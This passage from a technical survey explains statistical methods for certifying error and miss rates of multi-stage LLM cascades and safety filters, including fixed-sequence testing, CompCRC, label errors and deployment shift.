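For three thresholds, a combination must have a measured error rate of at most 0.4% to certify that its true rate is at most 5%. Even with no measured errors, certification needs 329 cases, compared with 59 for a single setting. The simple form of Hoeffding's inequality has a margin of 13 percentage points here, which is more than the 5% limit, so it can't certify any combination.

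Still, the test works better than the finite-grid theorem for small targets, because its p-values become sharper when the risk is low. With 101 thresholds and 500 cases, the theorem can't reach a 5% target. A provider could instead test for a risk of 4% with δ = 1%, which allows 4 errors. The average risk would then be at most 4% + 1% = 5%, as long as there is a safe fallback when no threshold passes.

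### Testing in a fixed order

Most of those million tests are wasted, since the provider needs only one good combination. In *fixed-sequence testing*, the provider orders the combinations before looking at the calibration data, tests them in turn, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

The procedure can certify a bad combination only if it certifies the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. No correction is therefore necessary. The argument is the same as for the high-probability rule with a single monotone risk, which in effect tests thresholds from the highest downwards. But fixed-sequence testing doesn't need monotonicity. If the risk rises and falls along the order, the guarantee still holds, though an early failure can stop the procedure before it reaches good combinations further on.

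With three thresholds, a provider could move all of them together from the strictest setting to the most lenient in 101 steps. Each step then allows 14 errors instead of 2, but the procedure never tests a combination off this path. According to He and colleagues, an earlier system called Task Cascades works much like this, moving all the thresholds of an assembled cascade along a prescribed sequence and stopping when a test fails.

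Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two compromises between testing one path and testing the whole grid. The first uses several starting points, each with an equal share of δ. With 20 starting points, each path allows 10 errors among 500 cases. The second is *graphical testing*, in which each combination starts with some share of δ, and that share moves to its neighbours if the combination passes its test. A provider can therefore concentrate δ on the settings that look most promising beforehand.

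Another option is to learn the order from data, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do by setting aside part of the calibration set. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for several competing objectives. Its method, Pareto Testing, uses the first part of the data to estimate the risks and other objectives, and keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on all of them. It then sorts these by how likely they are to pass and tests them in that order on the second part. Poor estimates from the first part don't invalidate the guarantee, because the order is fixed before the tests begin.

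Halving the data also lowers the error rate that each test allows. With 250 cases left for testing, each test allows 5 errors (2.0%), compared with 14 errors in 500 (2.8%) when the order is chosen without data. The full Bonferroni correction allows only 0.4%.

### When a looser first stage helps the second

Search engines usually retrieve a set of candidate documents with a fast model and then rank them with a slower one. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, set a threshold for each step. The first loss is the share of relevant documents that retrieval misses. The second loss also measures missing documents but gives more weight to the most relevant ones. Loosening either threshold keeps more documents, which lowers the second loss. In MultiRisk, by contrast, letting more cases through the first stage raises the second loss.

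The losses here are monotone, but the first threshold still depends on the calibration data, which breaks the symmetry that the conformal proof needs. Xu and colleagues offer three methods:

- **Testing.** With m values for each threshold, they test every first threshold at level δ/m. For each one that passes, they test the second thresholds in a fixed order, from the loosest to the strictest, also at δ/m. Both targets then hold with probability at least 1 − δ.
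- **Conformal calibration on all the data.** They apply the one-stage rule twice. The first target holds on average at any sample size, but the second only in the limit of infinite data.
- **Conformal calibration on split data.** They set each threshold on a separate part of the sample, which gives an expectation guarantee for both targets. This requires a known first threshold at which every case can still meet the second target.

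The experiments compared these methods on two public collections of search queries, with ten repetitions each. On the Microsoft collection, with both targets at 10%, the second risk was 9.8% for the unsplit conformal method, 9.7% for the split method and 7.7% for the testing method. The result lists averaged 68, 77 and 70 documents, respectively. When the second target was 20%, the unsplit method's risk was 20.1% on both collections. This slight excess is consistent with a guarantee that holds only in the limit, but it could also be due to chance. The split method's guarantee requires a known threshold, which was not available in practice. The experiments estimated it from the calibration data, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

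Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC) also gives a finite-sample guarantee for two such losses, but it uses all the data for both steps instead of splitting it. Andéol and co-authors developed it for object detection in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). The first threshold determines which of a detector's boxes to keep, and later parameters set how far to widen each box or how many labels to attach to it.

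The method computes two versions of the first threshold. It computes λ⁺ after adding an imaginary case with the maximum loss to the calibration data, as in ordinary conformal risk control, and λ⁻ after adding one with a loss of 0 instead. If 99 cases have losses of 0 or 1 and the target is 10%, λ⁺ allows 9 errors and λ⁻ allows 10. The provider calibrates the second parameter as if λ⁻ were in use, then deploys λ⁺.

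The proof mirrors the one for MultiRisk. The real loss of the new case lies between 0 and the maximum, so the symmetric threshold, which treats all n + 1 cases alike, lies between λ⁻ and λ⁺. Calibrating at λ⁻ makes the second parameter at least as cautious as its symmetric counterpart. Deploying λ⁺ cannot raise the second loss, provided that this loss decreases as either parameter increases. The second target must also be attainable at λ⁻, because widening boxes can't recover an object whose box has been removed. Under these conditions, each average risk is within its target.

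The shortcut that makes MultiRisk's auxiliary thresholds unnecessary does not work here, because an object that the detector drops in the first step still counts as a loss in the second.

### The error rate among accepted cases

All the risks so far are averages over every case. A provider may instead want to limit the error rate among the answers a system gives. Suppose a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. Its errors are 2% of all queries but 20% of the accepted ones.

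The second number is harder to control because its denominator changes with the threshold. A stricter threshold removes both right and wrong answers, so the ratio can rise or fall. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) splits this problem into two stages. The first threshold selects the cases on which the model is confident, and conformal risk control then sets the second threshold using only the selected calibration cases.

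If the first threshold, which selects cases, were fixed in advance, the selected calibration cases and a selected new case would be exchangeable, and the usual proof would apply. Choosing that threshold from the calibration cases alone breaks the exchangeability. One version of the method therefore recomputes the threshold with each new case included, which is possible because selection uses the score and not the unknown label. This version has an exact guarantee in expectation but repeats the calculation for every new case. The other version uses only the calibration set and has a high-probability guarantee.

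Selection leaves fewer calibration cases for later thresholds. If the first stage accepts a tenth of 500 cases, only 50 remain for the second threshold. A 5% target needs at least 19 cases, so 50 are enough, but they allow only one error.

### Splitting one error budget across stages

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CompCRC, a method that limits the total error of a chain of language models. Each model answers a query and gives a confidence score. If the score reaches the stage's threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the next, more expensive model tries. The total error, called the *accepted-error risk*, is the probability that some stage accepts a wrong answer.

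At most one stage accepts each query, so the total risk is the sum of the stages' contributions:

total risk = P(stage 1 accepts a wrong answer) + … + P(stage K accepts a wrong answer)

Each stage's contribution to the total error rate must be the number of wrong answers it accepts divided by the number of all queries. If there are 100 queries and a stage accepts ten answers, two of them wrong, it contributes 2%, not 20%. If each stage's contribution is within its share of the budget, the total is within the whole budget. The stages don't need to be independent, because averages add up whether or not the errors are related.

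CompCRC divides the labelled data by purpose. It uses one part to build candidate settings, each with a threshold and a budget share for every stage, and a second part to choose the candidate with the lowest cost per correct answer. A separate certification set for each stage then checks the chosen setting. Stage k passes if

(m_k + 1)/(n_k + 1) ≤ its share of the budget

where m_k is the number of wrong answers that the stage accepts among its n_k certification queries. The provider deploys the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a fallback.

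The thresholds are fixed by this point, so their effect on later stages doesn't matter for the proof. Separate certification sets are unnecessary for the same reason. The proof adds up one expectation per stage and doesn't require different data for each, so every stage could be checked on all the certification queries.

The guarantee averages over deployment and fallback together and counts the fallback as having no accepted errors, so it can hold even when a deployed stage is over budget. In the experiments, the first stage had 318 certification queries and a budget share of 26.3%. A setting with a true contribution of 28% would pass that check with about one certification set in five. The average over all sets would stay far below the budget, but a provider who drew one of the passing sets would run a stage that exceeds it.

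Sun and colleagues tested a chain of three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). They set the total budget at 0.45, which allows the system to accept wrong answers to almost half of all queries. All stages passed on all three benchmarks. The table compares the cascade with using the 9-billion-parameter model for every query, on the same 300 test queries per benchmark. Costs are shown as multiples of the average cost of a basic routing method.

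| | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: cost | Middle model: accuracy | Middle model: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model alone is more accurate and cheaper than the cascade every time, and its measured error is well below 0.45. The experiment therefore shows that the certification procedure runs, but not that this cascade is worth deploying. But CompCRC's accepted-error rate was 1.33 to 2.00 percentage points lower than that of a version with one check for the whole system, a difference of four to six answers on 300 queries.

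Of the budgets that Sun and colleagues tried, the smallest that passed was 0.35 for MMLU, 0.30 for GSM8K and 0.40 for HellaSwag. The guarantee applies only to a budget fixed in advance, so a provider can't try several and claim the guarantee for the smallest one that passes.

Dividing the budget also causes some of the failures. On GSM8K with a budget of 0.25, the corrected error rates of the three stages added up to only 0.18, but the cascade failed because the third stage had accepted 11 wrong answers and its share of the budget allowed 10. The benefit of dividing the budget is that the provider learns which stage to fix.

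Another problem with the MMLU results is that the three stages together accepted wrong answers to about 40% of queries in certification, but 17% on the test set. Chance can't explain such a gap with samples of 300 or more, so the certification questions were probably much harder than the test questions. The guarantee assumes that both sets come from the same population. The error fell here, but it would have exceeded the budget if the test questions had been harder by the same amount.

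### Searching along tracks

CascadeFilter (He et al.) keeps the single error limit and searches for the cheapest pair of thresholds that meets it. Because the error falls as λ₂ increases but can rise or fall as λ₁ increases, it arranges the grid into *tracks*, each of which fixes λ₁ and runs through the values of λ₂ from the strictest to the most lenient. It applies fixed-sequence testing within each track and divides δ equally among the tracks.

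The experiments used up to 32 values of λ₁ and 64 of λ₂. A Bonferroni correction over all 2,048 pairs would test each pair at level δ/2048, while testing by track uses δ/32. Adding more values of λ₂ doesn't lower this level, because a track can contain a false certification only if its first bad pair is falsely certified. The search returns the cheapest certified pair. It may miss a cheaper safe pair if the sample provides too little evidence that the pair is safe.

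Xu and colleagues use the same arrangement in their testing method, but they also test each first threshold against its own target. CascadeFilter has only one target, which applies to the complete cascade.

CascadeFilter also differs in its population, which is a fixed archive of documents. It draws the calibration set from this archive at random without replacement. Only that draw is random, so the documents don't need to be independent or come from a common distribution. He et al. use a version of the betting test by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that accounts for the documents remaining after each draw. Suppose the test is whether 1,000 of an archive's 10,000 documents are errors. If the first 500 labels contain 20 errors, the other 9,500 documents would have to contain 980, or 10.3%, and the next bet is against that rate. The provider has to calibrate again for a new archive.

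Each calibration label comes from the reference model (GPT-5.5 in the experiments), so the guarantee covers only agreement with that model. A provider who wants to guarantee correctness also needs an upper bound on the reference model's error rate.

The betting test needs many labels on small archives. With 32 tracks, δ = 5% and a 10% error limit, the gambler's money must reach 640 times its starting value. For an archive of 9,378 records, this takes at least 119 labels without an error, because the method limits the size of each bet. Since the losses are all 0 or 1, an exact test could do the same with about 62 labels.

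In the results reported by He and colleagues, the full search cost less than half as much as the version with a Bonferroni correction over all pairs. They have not yet audited these nominal costs. They also repeated the calibration 20 times on each of 13 tasks, and agreement fell below the 90% target in 9 of the 260 runs, or 3.5%, which looks consistent with δ = 5%.

But six of those nine came from the same task, deciding whether a conversation about a flight ended in a cancellation. If the true failure rate were at most 5%, the probability of six or more failures in 20 runs would be about 1 in 3,000. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even though any of the 13 tasks could have had such a result by chance. He and colleagues say that they need the logs of the individual runs to find the cause, and that the results don't yet confirm the guarantee in practice. The fault may be in the software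 rather than the proof, but a provider who relied on this implementation would have no guarantee until someone finds it.

### Choosing a procedure

For a chain of refusal filters with a separate budget for each stage, MultiRisk or its simpler variant makes the best use of a few hundred cases. A provider with one limit on total error must choose between an expectation guarantee, which CompCRC gives for frozen thresholds, and a high-probability guarantee from testing. Testing suits a system that the provider calibrates once, and a short list of combinations chosen beforehand is usually better than a fine grid. The full grid makes sense only with thousands of cases or a lenient error target.

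| Method | Loss structure | Guarantee | Use of calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRisk | Each stage's loss falls with its own threshold and rises with earlier ones | Expectation, for every stage | One exchangeable set for all stages |
| Conformal risk control on a finite grid | Any bounded loss, with a safe last threshold | Expectation, up to an excess of D(m, n) | One independent set |
| Learn then Test with Bonferroni | Any bounded losses, any number of thresholds | High probability, for all targets together | One independent set |
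| Fixed-sequence testing | Any bounded losses, most useful when nearly monotone along the order | High probability, for all targets together | One independent set, with the order fixed beforehand |
| Pareto Testing | Any bounded losses with competing objectives | High probability, for all targets together | Two parts, one for the order and one for the tests |
| Two-stage control, testing | Second loss falls with both thresholds | High probability, for both targets together | One independent set |
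| Two-stage control, conformal | Second loss falls with both thresholds | Expectation for stage 1, only in the limit for stage 2 | One independent set |
| Two-stage control, split | As above, with a known safe first threshold | Expectation, for both stages | Two parts, one per stage |
| SeqCRC | Later losses fall with both parameters | Expectation, for every step | One exchangeable set for all steps |
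| Selective Conformal Risk Control | Monotone loss among selected cases | Expectation, or high probability in the faster version | One set, plus each new case's score in the exact version |
| CompCRC | Total error is a sum of stage contributions | Expectation, for deployment and fallback together | Separate parts to build, choose and certify |
| CascadeFilter | Total error falls with the second threshold only | High probability, relative to a reference model | One random sample without replacement from a fixed archive |

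## Does the guarantee bound the harm that passes a safety filter?

The guarantee bounds the harm that passes a safety filter only if the loss counts that harm, and MultiRisk's losses penalize refusals instead. In its language-model experiment, the algorithm kept these losses close to their targets, but nobody measured how many harmful answers got through. To limit those answers, a provider needs a loss that counts them and a calibration set with enough correctly labelled harmful cases.

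### The language-model experiment

Joshi and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about model answers, and used 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, answered each prompt. Three scores then decided whether the user would see the answer:

- **S₁** is the average of the probabilities that Llama Guard 3 gives to violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm.
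- **S₂** is the same kind of average for non-violent crimes, defamation and privacy.
- **S₃** is the perplexity of the answer.

If any score was above its threshold, the system replaced the answer with "Sorry, I can't answer that." Neither harm score uses eight of Llama Guard's fourteen categories of harm. Averaging also dilutes a strong signal, so an answer with a probability of 0.9 for violent crimes and 0 for the other two categories has the same S₁ as an answer with 0.3 for all three.

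The costs came from a reward model, which rates how helpful an answer is. The cost of stopping a case was how unhelpful the refusal was, and the final cost of letting it through was how unhelpful the original answer was. Each target began at 10% of the largest cost in the calibration set. Joshi and colleagues then raised one target at a time to 50% and averaged the test results over ten random splits of the same 1,000 cases.

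MultiRisk and MultiRisk-Base kept the three average risks close to their targets across this range. They also had a lower average final cost than three versions of Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction.

Part of that advantage comes from how Joshi and colleagues set the baseline's targets. Learn then Test gives a high-probability guarantee, so they converted each target β into a stricter one:

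(β − δ·V_max)/(1 − δ)

This assumes that whenever the high-probability guarantee fails, the risk equals the maximum cost. With β at 10% of V_max and δ = 5%, the baseline has to meet a target of 5.3% of V_max. In practice, when a threshold violates its target, the risk is usually well below the maximum cost. The baseline also used p-values from the normal approximation, which are valid only in the limit of large samples.

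### What the experiment controlled

Llama Guard's scores determine which answers the system refuses, but no loss depends on whether a returned answer is harmful. Joshi and colleagues plot the final cost against each target and describe the curves as trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, although neither axis measures harm.

The final cost can even favour harmful answers. Clear, complete instructions for a crime may be very helpful to the person who asked for them, so letting them through could add little to the average cost. The project that produced the reward model also trained a separate model to rate harmfulness, but the experiment did not use it.

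Averages over ten splits also say little about a single calibration, whose risk can exceed its target even when the average does not.

Joshi and colleagues estimated the maximum cost from the calibration set and shifted all costs so that the smallest calibration cost was 0. A new case has up to a 1 in 501 chance of costing more than all 500 calibration cases, and the published proof does not cover this possibility.

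Unless the new case has the largest cost of the 501, the estimated maximum equals the maximum over all 501 cases, and the proof still works. If the new case has the smallest cost, its shifted cost is negative and can't raise the average. The average risk can therefore exceed its target by at most 1/501 of the average largest cost among the 501 cases. If the target is 10% of the largest cost, the average risk is at most about 10.2% of it.

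### A loss that counts misses

Let H be 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. A provider could also use larger values for more serious harm. The loss from misses is

M(λ₁, …, λ_m) = H if S₁ ≤ λ₁, …, S_m ≤ λ_m, and 0 otherwise

Raising any threshold can only add to the cases that the chain lets through, so M rises or stays the same. The refusal loss L_j, by contrast, falls as λ_j rises.

Conformal risk control can limit this loss directly when there is a single stage. *CORA* (2026) does this for software agents that operate mobile apps, using a risk score for each proposed action. The same method works for several stages if the provider moves all the thresholds along one path fixed in advance, from strictest to most lenient, because M never decreases along such a path.

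A provider can always meet a limit on misses alone, since a filter that refuses everything has no misses. Meeting that limit becomes difficult when the provider also limits refusals or false alarms.

### Limits that cannot hold together

Suppose the ten invented cases are the whole population, with F and J harmful. The provider wants misses to be at most 5% of all cases and false alarms at most 20%. The next table shows four settings.

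| λ₁ | λ₂ | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.90 | 1 (F) | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 (F) | 2 (E, I) |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 3 (G, H, I) |
| 0.91 | 0.30 | 0 | 5 (B, D, E, H, I) |

No other setting does better. One miss is already 10% of the cases, so the chain must stop F, which requires λ₁ below 0.38 or λ₂ below 0.40. Setting λ₁ below 0.38 also stops the harmless cases G, H and I, while setting λ₂ below 0.40 means that five harmless cases cannot pass both stages. Either way, the provider has at least three false alarms, or 30%. More calibration data would not help, because the scores rank harmless cases above a harmful one.

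The same conflict appears in real classifiers. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used calibration to limit false alarms on legitimate emails. With scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4, calibration reduced the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of 10,000 emails are bad, that means about 314 fewer false alarms and 13 more missed bad emails.

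MultiRisk's thresholds can help show whether a set of limits is achievable. The argument for calibrating in stage order holds for any final cost, including H. So for a known population, no other thresholds that meet the refusal targets let less harm through. If the miss rate is still too high at MultiRisk's thresholds, the provider has to improve the scores or relax a limit.

A provider with finite data can calibrate the thresholds using MultiRisk, freeze them, and test the miss rate on separate harmful examples. The test needs no correction for multiple thresholds because it evaluates only one setting.

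*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) limits misses instead. Its guard is a general-purpose language model that answers only "block" or "allow", so it has no threshold to adjust. The CPS method writes a pool of candidate instructions for the guard, certifies those whose miss rate is below a target, and keeps the certified candidate that lets the most harmless requests through. If no candidate is certified, it deploys none. A companion method, CRISP, uses restricted feedback from certification to write better candidates.

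In tests on four datasets, the selected instructions met the target for misses and let more harmless requests through when the target was looser. This approach doesn't guarantee limits on both misses and false alarms, which may be incompatible, so the provider has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

### Misses as a share of what?

The loss M is an average over all cases, most of which are usually harmless. If 0.2% of requests are harmful, a system with no filter lets through harmful requests at a rate of 0.2% of all traffic, which already meets a limit of 0.5%.

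The next table compares using no filter with using a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and stops 1% of harmless ones. Of a million requests, 2,000 are harmful, and the filter lets 200 of them through.

| Harmful requests that pass, as a share of | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| Harmful requests | 100% | 10% |
| Requests that pass | 0.20% | 0.02% |

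Only the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that pass the filter, shows directly whether the filter works. The share of all requests that are harmful and pass equals the miss rate times the harmful share of traffic. A limit of 0.5% of all requests could therefore be strict for a service where half of requests are harmful, but it has no effect on one where 0.2% are.

*CORA* has the same problem. It suggests a target of 1% so that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If fewer than 1% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, the agent can execute every proposal and still meet the target. The loss also averages over all proposed actions, including blocked ones, so if the agent executes only half of its proposals, a risk of 1% means that 2% of the executed actions are harmful.

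In the million requests above, the filter stops 9,980 harmless requests and 1,800 harmful ones. About 85% of the requests it stops are harmless, even though its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests it stops) is only 1%.

### How many harmful examples certification takes

To limit the miss rate among harmful cases, the provider needs harmful calibration cases, because harmless ones carry no information about that rate. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 500 requests contains one harmful request on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

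Jawad and colleagues use the exact binomial bound and count only the malicious examples. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% stops all m independent harmful cases with probability 0.999ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 2,995. To certify a miss rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, a provider therefore needs 2,995 harmful examples with no misses. If the filter misses one, the provider needs 4,742. The next table shows the minimum number of examples for other targets, assuming no misses.

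| Largest acceptable miss rate | Expectation guarantee | 95% confidence | Random requests needed to find the examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | about 14,500 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that 0.2% of requests are harmful and that the provider can recognize all of them. Labelling 1.5 million requests by hand is rarely practical, so providers may prefer to collect harmful examples separately. This is statistically valid if the examples are independent draws from the harmful requests that the filter will receive. Examples written by testers may not be representative, even if there are thousands of them.

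These minimums are also practical only for a filter that is much better than its target. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, stops all 2,995 examples only 22% of the time. To pass with 90% probability, a filter must miss no more than about 1 in 28,000 harmful cases. A provider with a slightly worse filter needs a larger sample that allows some misses.

Testing several filters requires more data because CPS divides the tolerance δ among its candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, each needs 5,989 examples without a miss to certify a miss rate of at most 0.1%.

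### Why stage miss rates cannot be multiplied

Certifying each stage separately and multiplying the miss rates would require fewer harmful examples. Two stages with miss rates of 3.16% would have a combined rate of 0.1% if their errors were independent. About 115 harmful examples without a miss would be enough to certify both rates together with 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 for the complete chain.

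But the stages' separate miss rates do not determine the combined rate. Suppose a chain has two refusal filters, each of which would miss 100 of the same 1,000 harmful cases. A case gets through only if both filters miss it, so the combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0%, if the two groups of 100 don't overlap, to 10%, if they are the same cases.

For stages with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the combined rate is

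p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 10%, this is 1% + 9%·ρ. Independent errors give 1%, and a correlation of just 0.3 gives 3.7%.

Positive correlation is likely when some cases are hard for every model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on 1,000 items where they had to judge how one sentence relates to another. The models came from seven families and were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. Multiplying their error rates predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 0.04 items, but all nine were wrong on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine votes carried as much information as

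9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that a panel of ten models was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Neither study measured a chain of safety filters, so the correlations there may differ. Separate measurements can mislead about false alarms too: Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, predicted a false-refusal rate of 60% for seven safeguards from their individual rates, but measured 83% for the complete system.

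By the chain rule of probability, the combined miss rate is the first stage's miss rate times the second stage's miss rate *among harmful cases that the first stage missed*. These are often the hardest cases, so the second stage's overall miss rate is a poor substitute. The provider can estimate the combined miss rate directly by running every harmful example through the complete chain and counting those that pass. The 2,995 examples are then enough for any number of stages, however correlated the stages are.

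### Stages that escalate before they refuse

Some deployed systems refuse only when two stages both flag an exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that protects the company's Claude models. The first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations. It sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful second stage, which makes the final decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version, which used a small language model as its first stage, escalated about 10% of traffic.

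The first stage only escalates cases to the second and doesn't refuse them itself, so it can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users. The whole system never has more false alarms than the second stage would have alone. But a harmful case gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage misses 10% of harmful cases, the system misses 10% to 20% of them, compared with 0% to 10% if either stage could refuse on its own.

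This arrangement makes the miss budget simple to divide between the two stages. Each harmful case that gets through is passed by only one of them, either the first stage or, if the case is sent on, the second. As in CompCRC, the two contributions add up exactly, regardless of any correlation. In a chain of refusal filters, a harmful case passes only if every stage misses it, so there are no separate contributions to add.

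The published refusal figures also use different denominators. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues describe 0.05% as the share of all production traffic that the system flagged while running in the background. The two rates will be close if nearly all traffic is harmless. Neither measures the share of harmful requests that the system misses.

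### Errors in the labels

The reliability of a certified miss rate depends on the accuracy of the labels that mark which cases are harmful. He et al. show that, in general, a system's accuracy against the truth is at least its accuracy against the labels minus the label error rate. Likewise, when misses are measured as a share of all traffic, the true miss rate is at most the certified rate plus the label error rate. With a certified rate of 0.1% and errors in 1% of labels, the upper bound on the true miss rate is 1.1%.

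The label error rate that matters for the miss rate is the share of harmful cases labelled harmless, which can be large even when nearly all labels are correct. Suppose 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the labellers mark ten of those as harmless but make no other errors, so only 0.1% of labels are wrong. If the filter stops the ten requests labelled harmful and misses the other ten, its measured miss rate is 0%, but its true miss rate is 50%.

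This worst case is more likely if the labels come from a model that resembles the filter. For example, the filter might miss 100 of 1,000 harmful cases, and the labelling model might call 100 of the 1,000 harmless. If the errors are independent, about 90 of the 900 cases labelled harmful pass the filter, and the measured miss rate is the correct 10%. If both models fail on the same 100 cases, the harmful calibration set excludes all of them and the measured miss rate is 0%. For the same reason, a provider could not have used Llama Guard to label the answers in the MultiRisk experiment, because Llama Guard's scores decide which answers pass.

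Labels can also make a filter look worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 apparent failures of its open safety classifier and concluded that annotators often label borderline cases harmful, which inflates the measured miss rate. But a review of failures alone can't find harmful cases that both the annotators and the classifier marked harmless.

People often disagree about what a safety system should do. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and they initially agreed on 85.5%. If each item has one correct answer, at least one annotator was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 7.2%. Some of these disagreements would not matter to a filter that only allows or stops items. The project also sent the disagreements to adjudication, so the final labels should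 be more accurate.

Model judges can come close to this level of agreement. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a majority vote of five models matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses. Agreement was lowest on whether a response was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures agreement between two raters on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), kappa between model judges and people was 0.74 for whether a final response was unsafe, based on 80 examples.

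Percentage agreement can be high even when kappa is low if most cases have the same label. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models as mental-health counsellors, a model agreed with expert annotators on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Agreement also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are better at recognizing explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A provider with only an overall agreement figure may therefore not know how reliable the labels are for the harm it cares about most.

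Reviewers agree with the labels much more often in some datasets. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two reviewers checked 128 training labels, and one agreed with all of them and the other with 127. But even if those 128 items were a random sample with no label errors, the error rate in the full training data could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, which is 23 times a miss target of 0.1%.

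## When does the guarantee stop holding after deployment?

Even with perfect labels, a guarantee lasts only while new cases remain exchangeable with the calibration cases. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a detector of malicious prompts to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. It flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. A provider can restore the guarantee by calibrating again on current traffic, but this requires new data and often new labels.

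### Where the proof fails

In the proof for conformal risk control, the comparison of λ̂ with the symmetric threshold λ′ holds for any traffic. The symmetry step can fail because it assumes that each of the n + 1 loss curves is equally likely to belong to the new case.

A change in traffic directly invalidates the guarantee. If a provider calibrates on English requests and then opens the service in another country, the new case comes from a different population and may be more likely than the calibration cases to have a high loss curve.

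Updating a score breaks the symmetry step even if the traffic stays the same, because the calibration curves come from the old score and the new case's curve comes from the new one. If an updated harm rater adds 0.05 to every score in the ten invented cases, the filter at λ₁ = 0.72 refuses both I and J instead of only J, although the ranking of the cases has not changed. A provider who kept the calibration cases can rescore them, unless the new rater's training data included them. If the language model changes, the provider also needs new answers to the stored prompts and new labels for those answers. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated scorer and collecting a fresh calibration set after every update.

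Changing an early threshold by hand can break the guarantee for later stages. The proof for MultiRisk requires the deployed first threshold, λ₁, to be no higher than the symmetric threshold used in the comparison for stage 2. If the provider later raises λ₁, for instance after complaints about refusals, this condition can fail and stage 2 can exceed its budget. Lowering λ₁ is safe for stage 2 because fewer cases reach it, but it can push stage 1 over its own budget.

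Repeatedly tuning a filter on one calibration set breaks the symmetry step even if nothing in the world changes, because the calibration cases have helped shape the filter and the new case has not. Suppose a provider tests 20 versions of a filter on the same 500 cases, and each version has a true error rate just above a 5% limit. The exact binomial rule accepts a version if it makes at most 16 errors, so each has a 3.4% chance of passing. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%.

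Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee if the provider lists the versions beforehand. It also works if the provider writes each version knowing only that the previous one failed, since this gives the provider no detail to tune on. But if the provider studies which calibration cases went wrong and rewrites the filter to fix them, the number of versions tried no longer measures how closely the filter fits the sample. The provider then needs new cases for the final calibration.

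Users can also change their behavior in response to the filter. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies this by letting the population depend on the deployed threshold. The new case then comes from a population that the calibration result helped to create, so nobody could have sampled it beforehand. Suppose a filter refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless requests, and each refused user sends the same request twice more. The refusal rate rises from 5% to 13.6% (150 of 1,100), although the filter still refuses the same 50 people. Deliberate evasion undermines the proof in the same way, because people change what they send to get past the filter.

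### How far the risk can rise

The *total variation distance* d between two populations is the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between them. It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations that don't overlap. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove that if a function takes values between 0 and B, its averages over the two populations differ by at most B·d.

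This lemma gives a bound for a filter whose new cases are independent of the calibration set. Once the provider has calibrated, the threshold is fixed, and the loss at that threshold is an ordinary function of the new case. For losses between 0 and 1, the risk under the new population is therefore at most d above the risk under the old one. Averaging over calibration sets gives

E[loss on a new case] ≤ β + d

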